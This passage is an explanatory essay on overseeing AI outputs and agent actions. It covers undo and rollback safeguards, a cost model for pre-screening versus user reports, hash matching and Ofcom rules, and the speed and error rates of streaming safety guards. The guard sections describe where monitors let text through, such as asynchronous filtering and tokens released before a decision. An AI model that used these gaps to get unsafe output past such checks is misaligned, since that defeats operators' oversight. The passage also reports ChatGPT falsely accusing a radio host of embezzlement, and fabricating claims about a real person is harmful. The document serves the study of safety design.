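The case for judging outputs afterwards is different when an AI agent acts for a user, such as by sending emails or editing files. In an early version of this case, *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed "post-facto validation", in which a person judges the result of the agent's action. People at the time usually checked a model's code or proposed action before running it, which is difficult because code is hard to understand. For example, a user can more easily see that a folder contains the wrong files than find the error in the script that moved them.

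An agent's mistake can do damage before anyone reviews it, so Patil and colleagues made their proposal depend on two safeguards. The first is an undo function in their software, GoEX, which carried out the model's actions and looked for a way to reverse each one, such as deleting a message the agent had posted. If GoEX had no reverse command on record, it had the language model write one and recorded whether the command worked.

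Users could undo database changes in two ways. The model could write a reversing command, which GoEX tested on a small mock database, or the database could hold the change as an unfinished transaction until the user approved it. Unlike a model-written command, holding the change guarantees that it can be undone. It is also close to pre-screening, since nothing becomes permanent until someone has checked it.

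The other safeguard, "damage confinement", is for actions that nobody can reverse. Patil and colleagues imagine an assistant that sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. The user can't unsend the email, but could have prevented the mistake by allowing the assistant to read email and not send it. The researchers also accept that checking results is not always best. They write that tasting a cake may tell you more than reading its recipe, but that with an audit report it might be better to check the process.

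Later systems prepare for recovery in more detail. SagaLLM, a 2025 system described in *POLAR* (2026), writes compensating actions while planning a task and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. POLAR itself works out a recovery sequence before the agent acts, so that a person can inspect it before approving the action. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns both the agent and its environment to an earlier checkpoint while keeping information from the failed attempt. Such features remain uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent memory, found only 27 with any rollback mechanism and none that reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required.

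*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world. Developers can always roll back the agent's knowledge by cutting the later part of its context, but they can only partly reverse its effects on the world, such as a person having read a harmful answer.

To estimate how many agent actions are reversible, Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools into five classes. Agents can use these tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. The least reversible class contains 115 tools, about 21%, and includes deliberately sending content to outsiders, even if the sender can delete the message later. Without the 333 tools in the safest class, the share rises to 57%.

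These labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI help and moved 67 to a less reversible class and six to a more reversible one. The registry may therefore understate the problem, although some of the differences came from how broadly the review counted outside observers.

Waghmare and Sufi found that sorting actions this way did not spare users approval requests compared with a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data. When they replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs, their system would have asked for permission 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule.

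Their file tests also show that undoing a change gets harder with time. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased edits that a colleague had made since. A more careful merge kept the colleague's edits when they were in a separate paragraph, but could not resolve overlapping ones. A user who waits a few days to undo an agent's mistake may therefore erase other people's work.

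## The case for choosing by type of harm

Some AI mistakes are easy to reverse and others are permanent, so a company has little reason to oversee them all in the same way. It could check for weapons instructions before releasing an answer and wait for users to report wrong opening hours. Supporters of this approach argue that pre-screening and post-hoc flagging each have drawbacks, and that the size of those drawbacks depends on the kind of harm. Online platforms have long worked this way. They automatically compare uploads with known child abuse images, but mostly wait for complaints about defamation.

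### Comparing the costs

Pre-screening delays every output, blocks some harmless ones and misses some harmful ones. Its average cost per output is:

$$C_{\text{pre}} = d + (1-p)\,f\,c + p\,(1-r)\,H$$

Here $p$ is the share of outputs that are harmful, and $H$ is the harm each one does if nobody stops it. Delay causes a loss of $d$ per output. The filter blocks a share $f$ of harmless outputs, with a loss of $c$ for each one blocked. Its recall is $r$, so it misses a share $1-r$ of harmful outputs.

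Post-hoc flagging has a different set of costs:

$$C_{\text{flag}} = p\,(1-q)\,H + p\,q\,s\,H + W$$

Users report a share $q$ of harmful outputs, and the first term is the harm from the ones they never report. The second term is the harm that reported outputs do before the company removes them, which is a share $s$ of their total harm. $W$ is the harm from wrongful removals, averaged over all outputs.

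Reports therefore prevent a share $q(1-s)$ of all harm, while the filter prevents a share $r$. Setting the two costs equal gives the level of harm at which the company should be indifferent between them:

$$H^{*} = \frac{d + (1-p)\,f\,c - W}{p\,[\,r - q(1-s)\,]}$$

If $r$ is larger than $q(1-s)$, pre-screening is the better choice whenever a harmful output does more than $H^{*}$ in damage. If $r$ is smaller, reports prevent more harm than the filter does, and the only reason to pre-screen would be to avoid very damaging wrongful removals.

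Suppose one output in 1,000 is harmful. The filter catches 95% of harmful outputs and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones. Each wrongly blocked output counts as a loss of 1 unit, and delay counts as a loss of 0.001 units per output. Users report half the harmful outputs, and the company removes each reported output after half its harm has happened. For simplicity, this invented example leaves out wrongful removals and the cost of reviewing reports. Both omissions favour flagging.

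$$C_{\text{pre}} = 0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.005 + 0.001 \times 0.05 \times H = 0.005995 + 0.00005H$$

$$C_{\text{flag}} = 0.001 \times (0.5 + 0.25) \times H = 0.00075H$$

Pre-screening is better once $H$ exceeds $0.005995 / 0.0007$, or about 8.6 units. One unit is the harm of wrongly blocking one harmless request, so the filter is worth having if a harmful output is at least as bad as nine such blocks.

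At these error rates, the filter blocks about five harmless outputs for each harmful one it catches, so its precision is only 16%. Rejecting it for low precision would be a mistake if preventing the harm were worth 50 units, but correct if preventing it were worth 5.

If users report 90% of harmful outputs and only 10% of the harm from those outputs happens before removal, reporting prevents 81% of all harm. The filter's advantage then falls from 70 percentage points to 14, and the threshold rises to about 43 units.

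### Adding reports behind a filter

A company can also use both designs, so that users report what the filter misses. Ignoring wrongful removals again, the cost becomes:

$$C_{\text{both}} = d + (1-p)\,f\,c + p\,(1-r)\,[1-q(1-s)]\,H$$

The table gives the cost per 1,000 outputs for three levels of harm. "Weak reports" means users report half the harmful outputs and half the harm happens before removal. "Strong reports" means users report 90% of the harmful outputs and 10% of the harm happens before removal.

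| Harm per harmful output | Filter only | Weak reports only | Filter and weak reports | Strong reports only | Filter and strong reports |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 7.0 | 15.0 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 11.0 | 75.0 | 9.7 | 19.0 | 6.9 |

For a harm of 5 units, reports alone are cheapest even when they are weak. At 100 units, the company should use both a filter and reports.

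Most large AI companies already have a report button, so they have to decide whether to add a filter to it. Adding a filter is slightly easier to justify than replacing the reports with one. The threshold falls from 8.6 to 8.4 units with weak reports, and from 43 to 33 with strong ones. The calculation assumes that users report the filter's misses as often as other harmful outputs, but a harmful answer that gets past a classifier may also be harder for a person to spot.

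### What moves the threshold

The rarity of a harm matters as much as its severity. If one output in 100,000 were harmful and the alternative were weak reports, pre-screening would be worthwhile only for harms above about 857 units. At one in 100 million, the threshold would be about 857,000 units. Many people would still accept 857,000 refused biology questions to prevent one mass-casualty attack, so weapons instructions are a good candidate for pre-screening even though almost nobody seriously asks for them.

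More accurate filters lower the threshold. Anthropic's latest weapons classifiers refused 0.05% of queries in live traffic, a tenth of the wrongful-block rate in the example. At that rate, the threshold would fall from 8.6 to about 2.1 units, and delay would account for two-thirds of the filter's fixed burden.

The result also depends on whose losses the company counts. A customer who gets a wrongful refusal may cancel a subscription, so the company has a direct reason to avoid such refusals. But when a chatbot helps a fraudster write a convincing letter, the victim may never have used the chatbot. A company that counts only its own losses will set $H$ too low and rely on reports too often. Regulators can correct this by requiring checks for particular harms, as Ofcom has begun to do in Britain.

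### Hash matching for known images

Platforms find known child abuse images by hash matching, which compares each upload's digital fingerprint, or hash, with the hashes of known illegal material. The platform can then remove any match "without anyone having to see it first", according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026).

A cryptographic hash of an image changes completely if someone alters one pixel, so platforms use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or compresses the image. Meta's PDQ, for example, produces a 256-bit hash, and a common setting treats two images as a match if no more than 31 bits differ. A higher limit finds more altered copies but also matches more unrelated images.

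Known abuse images suit pre-screening by almost every measure in the comparison. The harm is extreme and continues each time someone views the image. People who seek out such images will not report them. A person has usually already judged the original, so the software only has to recognise a copy, which it can do quickly and with few mistakes. Context rarely matters, because hardly anyone has a lawful reason to upload these images to a social network.

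Someone still has to find an image before its hash can go on a list. For intimate images shared without consent, the person in the picture can do this. StopNCII.org, run by the British charity SWGfL, lets people create a hash on their own device and send only the hash to participating platforms. According to Ofcom (2026), this also works for AI-generated deepfakes, and platforms can block a picture before anyone has shared it. In effect, the victim reports the image in advance, and the platform uses that report to pre-screen uploads.

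StopNCII protects privacy by never receiving the picture, so it cannot check whether the hash belongs to an intimate image or a holiday photograph. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) advises platforms to have people review more matches when nobody has verified the hash, or when the platform has set its software to favour recall, unless other technology can verify the content. It tells them to consider the severity of the harm, their confidence in the system and the effect of a mistake on the person who uploaded the picture, including lost income and how quickly the platform could reverse its decision. These factors are close to $H$, $f$ and $c$ in the cost comparison, though Ofcom does not quantify them.

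The draft also recommends reviewing material that the software missed, including what users report. User reports are therefore useful even for harms suited to pre-screening, because they are one of the few ways to find false negatives.

### Ofcom's 2026 rules

Ofcom chose hash matching to detect intimate image abuse in May 2026. Its *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) explains that some platforms already used the method, that there was evidence it worked, and that generative AI was making the abuse more common. Platforms covered by the rules had until 30 September to adopt it or prove that another method was equally effective. In early September, Ofcom started a programme to monitor compliance and warned of fines of up to 10% of a company's global annual revenue.

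The same companies must also respond to reports. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* lists a duty to take down illegal content swiftly once a company knows about it. Ofcom also plans to consult by the end of 2026 on changing its codes to reflect a legal requirement to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report. Under that rule, a new deepfake that matches no hash can still spread for two days after someone reports it, but a platform that leaves it up longer would be breaking the law.

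In November Ofcom extended these requirements to more sites and more kinds of material. Pornography sites will have to use hash matching to find child sexual abuse material, and other platforms will have to use it against terrorist material. Terrorist material is a harder case because a hash identifies the footage but not why someone posted it. As EFF's criticism of automated moderation shows, a news organisation or a human rights investigator may have a good reason to post the same footage as a propagandist.

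Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that large platforms will also have to look for uncatalogued child abuse images, but only in content that users share publicly. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

Ofcom had also proposed automatic detection of fraud, but dropped the idea for now. It said it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools that detect child abuse images, and would consult on other harms in 2027. Fraud can ruin people, so its severity was probably not the obstacle. A fraudulent investment advert can look almost identical to a lawful one, and a filter with a high false-positive rate would block many honest businesses. Ofcom's decision is a good example of choosing by how well software can detect a harm as well as by how bad the harm is.

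### Meta's figures on child exploitation

Meta's figures show that a platform can find most of the child sexual exploitation content it acts on without relying on reports. In the first half of 2026, Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of this content on Facebook and Instagram and found more than 97% of them before anyone reported them, according to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026). Meta's *Our Work to Fight Child Exploitation on Our Apps* (2026) gives a similar rate, over 96%, for the 13 million pieces the company removed between October and December 2025.

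Even at 97%, up to about a million items in six months did not count as proactive finds. The rate also includes items that Meta found after they appeared but before a user did, so it does not measure pre-screening alone.

The proactive rate also doesn't measure recall, because it leaves out everything that neither Meta nor its users found. Suppose a platform acts on 100 items and found 97 of them itself. Its proactive rate is 97% whether it missed another 10 items or another 10,000. If users stopped reporting, the rate would rise to 100%, even though the platform would be less safe.

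Some of what Meta missed was in advertising. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* alleges that Meta approved hundreds of paid adverts containing child sexual abuse material. It also cites a July 2026 BBC investigation that found Instagram adverts in India promoting such material, some with phrases like "child video". Meta says abusers increasingly place adverts that look harmless but lead to illegal material on other websites. Hash matching cannot catch these because the picture in the advert may be innocent. Meta has responded by using a language model to look for signs of hidden promotion and by improving its checks on where each advert leads.

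### Copyright matching and its disputes

YouTube's Content ID applies the same idea to copyright, where mistakes are more common because the same clip can be lawful in one video and unlawful in another. Copyright owners, such as record labels and film studios, give YouTube reference copies of their work and decide in advance what should happen when its software finds a match in an upload. They can block the video or track how many people watch it, but they usually choose to collect the money from its adverts.

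Content ID can identify a song or film but cannot determine whether the use is lawful. A critic who quotes 20 seconds of a film may have a good fair-use defence in the United States, but the software matches the clip just as it would match a pirated copy.

YouTube deals with this by letting uploaders dispute claims. The claimant, not YouTube, reviews the dispute first and has 30 days to release or uphold the claim. If the claimant upholds it, the uploader can usually appeal. The claimant must then release the claim or file a formal legal request to take the video down, which the uploader can answer with a legal notice. After that, the claimant has to go to court to keep the video offline.

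YouTube's copyright transparency report for the first half of 2021 lists about 722 million Content ID claims. Uploaders disputed 3.7 million of them, or about 0.5%, and 60% of those disputes, about 2.2 million, ended in the uploader's favour. That is 0.3% of all claims, which probably underestimates the system's mistakes, because uploaders who don't understand the process or fear a legal fight may let a wrong claim stand.

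Many of these mistakes are easier to correct because the dispute is over money. If an uploader disputes a claim promptly, YouTube can hold the advertising income and pay it to whoever wins, while the public can still watch the video. Each false positive in such cases therefore does little harm, which helps explain why YouTube can accept so many. But when a claim blocks a video about yesterday's election debate, winning the dispute a month later is much less useful.

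### Reports for harassment and defamation

Platforms rely more on reports when the meaning of a message depends on facts outside it. "See you at the school gate tomorrow" is ordinary from another parent but frightening from a former partner under a court order to stay away. A classifier that blocked the sentence would stop thousands of harmless messages. The recipient knows at once which it is and can explain that in a report.

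The disadvantage of relying on reports is that the victim has to read the message first. A platform can reduce this harm by filtering the cases that need little context to judge, such as an account that sends the same slur to 500 strangers, and leaving the rest to reports.

With defamation, the missing fact is whether a damaging statement is true. If a post says a local dentist lost her licence for fraud, neither the wording nor the picture can show whether she did. The dentist can point to the public register of licences. Other accusations are much harder to check, and a platform that receives a complaint may have to decide which of two people to believe while knowing nothing about either.

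In England and Wales, the Defamation Act 2013 gives website operators a defence against claims over posts that other people wrote. An operator can lose this defence if the claimant cannot identify the author, sends the operator a notice of complaint and gets no proper response. The Act thus gives operators a reason to act on complaints without making them check the truth of every post in advance.

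### Reader-rated notes for misleading claims

On X, volunteers write short notes that correct or explain misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. Meta's community notes work similarly.

A simple majority vote would let the larger political side control the notes. X's system instead looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. It does so by fitting a model that predicts how each user will rate each note:

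$$\hat{y}_{un} = m + a_u + b_n + v_u v_n$$

Here $\hat{y}_{un}$ is the predicted rating that user $u$ gives note $n$, from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful. The average rating is $m$, and $a_u$ reflects how generously the user rates notes. The numbers $v_u$ and $v_n$ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the software infers from past ratings, without data on anyone's politics. Their product is positive when the user and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. Finally, $b_n$ is the note's helpfulness after the model has accounted for viewpoint.

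In the basic version of the system, a note appears publicly once $b_n$ reaches 0.40. If only people on one side like a note, the product $v_u v_n$ can explain their ratings, so $b_n$ stays low. It rises when both sides find the note helpful, because viewpoint cannot explain that agreement.

A mistaken note does less damage than a mistaken removal because everyone can still read the post. Notes therefore suit disputed claims, where a platform is likely to make mistakes and people will accuse it of bias whatever it decides. But notes are slow, and the post keeps spreading while volunteers write and rate them. A note added the next day is too late to counter a false rumour that a polling station has closed.

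### Matching newly generated content

AI providers can adopt the platforms' categories more easily than the platforms' tools. Hash matching requires an earlier copy of the image, and a newly generated image has none. A user who asks for the same scene twice will get two pictures with different hashes.

AI companies can still check what users upload against known material. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports that some people upload abuse images to ChatGPT and ask it to describe them in detail. The company compares uploads with hashes of known material and uses a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, to find images that may be new. It can then stop the model from answering. This checks the request rather than the harmful output, which is a text description that no image hash could match.

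For new images and videos, OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends classifiers built specifically to detect child abuse material. It warns that the company's general moderation tool is no substitute, partly because the tool's category for sexual content involving minors covers only text. Thorn similarly says that general filters for adult content may miss child abuse material in training data. Labels such as "sexual content" are therefore too broad for choosing a check, because a company needs a separate detector for the most serious harm within the category.

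Providers cannot easily measure how well such a detector works on their own models. OpenAI said in 2025 that US law made it illegal to test an AI model by trying to produce abuse images, even simulated ones. Thorn reports that AI companies have blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content, but one cannot tell from that total how many succeeded. The recall $r$ is therefore particularly uncertain for one of the harms with the strongest case for pre-screening.

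This uncertainty does not weaken the case much. Even if the filter in the worked example had a recall of only 30% and nobody reported anything, pre-screening would still be worthwhile for any output more harmful than about 20 wrongful refusals, and an image of child sexual abuse is surely worse than that.

Hashes become useful again once someone finds a generated image. NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child exploitation, now keeps a list of hashes for AI-generated abuse material. Platforms can use the list to stop copies from spreading, although the person who made the image may be able to generate another in seconds.

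Copyright is a partial exception because AI models sometimes reproduce training material almost word for word, in which case a stored original exists. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, offers a filter that compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with public code on GitHub. The filter hides the suggestion if it finds a match or near match. This applies Content ID's method when the output is generated. The filter would not recognise a program that copies another's structure in different words.

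### Private answers and mixed harms

Reports about harassment and defamation are less useful when an AI output stays in a private chat. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters was not part of the conversation, so he could not flag the answer. He later sued OpenAI and lost, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer. The English defence for website operators would also fit such a case poorly, because it protects an operator that did not post the statement itself, and a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own model.

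Reader-rated notes have a similar problem, since a private answer usually has only one reader. A company could have experts rate recurring claims instead of individual answers, but it would first have to recognise the same claim when it is expressed in different ways.

For some harms, then, neither design works well. Suppose a filter for defamatory answers catches only 30% of them and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless outputs, and nobody reports the ones it misses. With the other figures from the worked example, the filter would be worth running only if each defamatory answer did more than about 70 units of harm. Below that, the company would need another approach, such as training the model to cite a source before accusing a named person of a crime.

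A single output can also cause several types of harm. For example, a user might ask for a video in which a real councillor confesses to taking bribes, with a hit song in the background and a donation link at the end. The video could be defamatory, breach copyright and be the start of a fraud. A platform that assigned it to only one queue might send it to a copyright team and overlook the donation link.

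The natural solution is to run a check for each harm and apply the strictest result. This multiplies the false positives. If ten independent classifiers each wrongly block 0.5% of harmless outputs, together they block:

$$1 - 0.995^{10} \approx 4.9\%$$

A rate of wrongful refusals that seems tolerable for each team would, combined across teams, mean about one wrongful refusal in 20 requests. Delay adds up less because the classifiers can run at the same time, so the user waits only for the slowest.

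Separate checks can also be too lenient. Suppose a video has a 6% chance of defaming someone, which would do 10 units of harm, and a 3% chance of assisting a fraud, which would do 20. The expected harm from each risk is 0.6 units. If blocking a harmless video does 1 unit of harm, a classifier that checks for only one of the risks should release the video. A system that adds the two should block it, because the combined expected harm is 1.2 units. Few companies could estimate the numbers this precisely, but the example is a reason to combine classifiers' scores instead of acting on each score separately.

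### Loosening oversight as evidence builds up

The right design for one type of harm can also change over time. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026), in the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot that Utah began that month, in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm a mistake can do.

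The pilot begins with pre-screening. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews every decision after it takes effect. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample. No stage depends on patients to report mistakes.

The cost comparison helps explain this order. At the start, nobody knows the AI's error rate, $p$. Having a doctor approve everything is slow and expensive, but it limits the damage while the company and the state find out. If errors prove rare, each hour of the doctor's time prevents less harm, and checking afterwards becomes more attractive. Anthropic took a similar path with Fable 5's biology classifier, although it relaxed what the classifier checks for and kept the timing of the check the same.

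A hundred patients are enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. If the physician finds no errors among $n$ patients, the highest error rate $e$ that is still plausible at the usual 95% level solves:

$$(1-e)^n = 0.05$$

For 100 patients, $e$ is about 3%, and for 500 it is about 0.6%. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not occurring in the first 500.

These figures also hold only if the physician notices every error. In the simulation with AI-drafted patient messages, doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors. If Nolla's reviewers did equally badly, a clean record after 100 patients would be consistent with an error rate of almost 9%. They may do much better, because checking a prescription against a short list is probably easier than spotting what a message has left out. Utah could find out by adding a few deliberately faulty prescriptions to the review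 queue, with safeguards to keep them from reaching patients.

A chatbot provider that copied the schedule would also have to account for its frequent model updates. A record of 500 good answers from one version is weaker evidence about the next, so the provider should return the system to an earlier stage after a large update.

Sampling also finds rare errors slowly. If a physician checked 50 prescriptions a week and one in 1,000 was wrong, the sample would include a faulty one about once every 20 weeks. A patient whose skin blistered would notice the problem within days, so even a pilot built around expert review needs an easy way for patients to report it.

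## How much delay and wrongful blocking pre-screening causes

A provider can check a chatbot's text before the user sees it and add well under a second of delay. Wrongful blocking is harder to keep low. Anthropic's latest weapons classifiers refuse 0.05% of live queries, while one streaming filter wrongly blocked 28% of requests in tests built from harmless questions that look dangerous. Human review is far slower than automated checks, and an edit on Wikipedia can wait two hours or two weeks.

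### Why a finished answer arrives late

A language model writes one token at a time, and most chatbots show the text as it appears. A provider that checks the complete answer before showing it can't display any of it until the model has finished writing. Almost all of the delay comes from this wait, because the check itself is quick.

Suppose an answer has $n$ tokens, the model needs $g$ seconds to write each one, and a check takes $r$ seconds. If the provider checks the whole answer at once, the first word appears after:

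$$T_{\text{whole}} = n\,g + r$$

If it checks and releases the text in chunks of $m$ tokens, the wait falls to:

$$T_{\text{chunk}} = m\,g + r$$

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that checks an answer sentence by sentence. The answers in its speed test averaged 160 tokens in 16 short sentences, and each check took 36 milliseconds. The table applies those figures to a model that writes 40 tokens a second and assumes that checking a single token takes 10 milliseconds.

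| What the provider holds back | Checks per answer | First text appears after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.03 seconds |
| Each token | 160 | 0.04 seconds |
| Each sentence | 16 | 0.29 seconds |
| The whole answer | 1 | 4.04 seconds |

An answer ten times as long would raise the last figure to about 40 seconds and leave the others unchanged.

After the first sentence, the user may not notice the checks. In SentGuard, the model writes the second sentence into a hidden buffer while the guard checks the first. Each check takes 36 milliseconds. Ten tokens take at least 62.5 milliseconds to write at speeds up to 160 tokens a second, so the guard always finishes before the next sentence is ready. Yu and colleagues estimated that overlapping the checks with the writing delays the end of the answer only by the 36 milliseconds of the final check. If the model stopped writing during each of the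 16 checks, the delay would be 576 milliseconds. At 320 tokens a second, the guard starts to fall behind, and the delay with overlapping checks rises to about 103 milliseconds.

Yu and colleagues found that a whole-answer check and overlapping sentence checks both delay the last word of an answer by 36 milliseconds. Chatbot users mostly notice when the first word arrives, so the two methods may not seem equally fast to them. The researchers also replayed stored answers instead of timing a live service, where guards would compete with other traffic for the same chips.

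### Keeping pace with the model

A guard can also run alongside the model without holding any text back. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, timed seven guards of this kind on Nvidia H100 chips. They took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. To judge whether that is fast enough, the researchers divided the guard's time per decision, $r$, by the average time the model takes to write a token, $\bar{g}$:

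$$\rho = \frac{r}{\bar{g}}$$

If $\rho$ is below 1, the guard reaches its decision before the next token appears, so it can stop the answer there. If it is higher, more text gets out while the guard is still working. The approximate number of extra tokens is:

$$L_{\text{extra}} = \max(0, \lceil \rho \rceil - 1)$$

The brackets around $\rho$ mean rounding up, so about one extra token gets through when the ratio is between 1 and 2, and about two get through when it is 2.5.

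All the pairs that Kavumba and colleagues measured had a ratio below 1. The highest was 0.97, for their largest guard paired with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that wrote a token every 9.8 milliseconds. With a 70-billion-parameter model, which took 99.2 milliseconds per token, the same guard had a ratio of about 0.1. Guards can thus keep up more easily with larger models, but doubling the smaller model's speed would raise its ratio to 1.94 and expose an extra token. These ratios are averages, so a single slow decision could let more tokens through.

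One extra token is often only part of a word, so the larger exposure is the text that appears before the guard detects a problem. Kavumba and colleagues tested their guard, StreamGuard, on 813 unsafe answers in which annotators had marked the first unsafe sentence. The largest version stopped 92.6% of the answers by the end of that sentence, stopped 2.5% later and missed 4.9%. Stopping by the end of the sentence counts as on time, even though the reader may have seen nearly all of it. This delay is probably acceptable for the start of a page-long insult, but not for a sentence that names the missing ingredient of a poison. For severe harms, the provider still needs to hold text back, however fast the guard is.

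### Judging an unfinished answer

Token-level guards often block sensitive but harmless text because they check it early, with less context, according to *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026). For example, a medical answer that contains the words "how to overdose" may be about to explain how to prevent an overdose.

Wrongful blocking is worst when a provider runs a classifier trained on complete answers on fragments. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model. It passed 93% of harmless answers when it read them whole, but only 63% when it judged them as they were being generated. Yu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3, a classifier designed for complete text, flagged 59% of the harmless answers in their own test set when it read them one sentence at a time.

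Frequent checking increases wrongful blocking because a harmless answer has to pass every check. If a guard wrongly flagged 0.48% of harmless sentences, and its mistakes were independent, it would stop about 7.4% of harmless answers with 16 sentences. A guard that checked each of an answer's 160 tokens would need an error rate of 0.048% per token to stop the same share. In practice, mistakes tend to cluster in the same answers, so guards can have somewhat higher error rates without stopping more harmless answers.

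Li and colleagues dealt with the problem by training a guard, the Streaming Content Monitor, on fragments from the start. They built a set of about 29,000 requests and answers, and in each harmful sentence they labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and ignored words such as "of". They also trained the monitor to predict whether the complete answer would be harmful, so that its scores for early words reflected how the answer was likely to continue.

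In use, the monitor counts the tokens it judges harmful and stops the answer when the count reaches a limit, $k$. It achieved a macro F1 score above 0.95 after reading, on average, the first 18% of an answer's tokens. F1 combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The macro score is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers. The largest version still stopped 2.3% of harmless answers. Providers can lower this rate by raising $k$. Raising it from 1 towards 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but reduced recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. The researchers suggest a low $k$ for a children's service and a higher one for customer support, where wrongly interrupting an answer is more likely to do harm than letting through a rude word.

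Whole sentences give a guard more context than single tokens. Averaged over five test sets, the sentence-level guard SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. On WildGuardTest, one of the sets, it caught 89% within two sentences, compared with 53% for a leading token-level guard with nearly the same false positive rate. SentGuard's false positive rate varied widely between sets and was 4.5% on WildGuardTest but 15.2% on Safe-RLHF.

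Waiting for the complete answer brings a small further gain. Kavumba and colleagues compared published scores on six sets of answers. The best whole-answer classifier had an average F1 of 83.6, against 81.9 for StreamGuard, which read one token at a time. For a long answer, the user would have to wait many seconds for that 1.7-point gain.

### Predicting how an answer will end

StreamGuard narrows the gap by estimating what the model is likely to write next. Given a request $x$ and the answer so far, $y_{\le t}$, it predicts the average harmfulness of the possible endings:

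$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,O(x,\; y_{\le t} + \text{ending})\,\right]$$

Here $O$ is a safety model's score for the completed answer, from 0 to 1. To create training examples, Kavumba and colleagues cut answers off partway and had four language models each write four endings for every partial answer. The safety model scored all 16 completed answers, and StreamGuard learned to predict their average score. A neutral opening such as "The" gets a low score, but "To build a bomb, first you must" gets a high one if most of its endings are harmful, even though it contains no instructions yet.

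When the researchers used the most harmful of the 16 endings instead of averaging them, StreamGuard stopped 95.1% of unsafe answers on time, up from 92.6%. But it also wrongly flagged 6.8% of harmless answers in a set designed to resemble dangerous ones, up from 4.5%.

FreoStream uses prediction only when a fast token-level guard raises an alarm. A second model summarises how the answer will probably continue, reasons about the whole answer and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the answer only if both models classify it as unsafe. This reduced the average rate of wrongful blocking on four sets of borderline requests from 28.37% to 7.20% for answers from GPT-4o, and from 19.38% to 9.37% for answers from DeepSeek-R1.

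A second check that can only overrule alarms might also release dangerous answers, but this effect was small in the tests. With GPT-4o, jailbreaks succeeded 12.5% of the time with the second check and 12.0% without it. With DeepSeek-R1, the rates were almost identical. Deciding what to do with the text during the second check is harder for a provider. Wang and colleagues let the main model keep writing, which saves time, but a provider then has to either hide the new text or let the user read a response that has already been flagged.

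### Showing text first and filtering it later

Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services hold text back by default until a filter has checked it, but developers can avoid the delay by choosing to show the text first. Amazon warns that this faster, asynchronous mode cannot mask sensitive information, such as a customer's phone number, because the user may already have seen it.

Microsoft's *Content streaming*, a guide for developers on its Azure service, guarantees a signal from the filter within about 1,000 characters (roughly 170 words) of the offending text. In the guide's sample exchange, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the service sends text up to about character 1,056 before the filter for protected material ends the response. This limit is a worst case, but it is much looser than what Kavumba and colleagues measured in the laboratory, where every guard on average reached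 its decision before the next token appeared.

Microsoft leaves cleanup to the developer and recommends that the app remove flagged text from the screen. It advises keeping the default mode for public chatbots in regulated industries and suggests the asynchronous filter for internal development tools and creative writing assistants. Text that the filter flags late may fall outside the company's Customer Copyright Commitment, so the developer takes on some legal risk in exchange for speed. Removing flagged text can spare a reader the rest of an abusive message, but it doesn't help when someone wanted the forbidden text and has already copied it.

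Microsoft had not yet opened the option for public preview when *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service* (Zarfati, 2023) introduced it, but all Azure customers can now turn it on. OpenAI's guardrails software gives developers a similar choice. It waits for every check by default, and OpenAI labels the alternative "Fast but Less Safe" in *Streaming vs Blocking*.

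Developers have an obvious reason to choose speed. AI SDK's troubleshooting page *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* describes text from Azure arriving "slow and in big chunks" and passes on users' advice to switch to the asynchronous filter, so a developer who finds it is likely to see the safety check as a fault to fix.

Checking smaller chunks might remove much of the annoyance without showing unchecked text. At 40 tokens a second, a 250-token buffer takes more than six seconds to fill, while a ten-token sentence takes a quarter of a second. If SentGuard's results hold in live services, the case for asynchronous filtering in ordinary chat is weak. It is stronger where a quarter of a second matters, as with code suggestions that appear while a programmer types.

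These measurements cover text only. Yu and colleagues point out that speech audio has no clear sentence boundaries, so a guard for a voice assistant would need another way to divide it.

### Thousands of refusals for ten harmful answers

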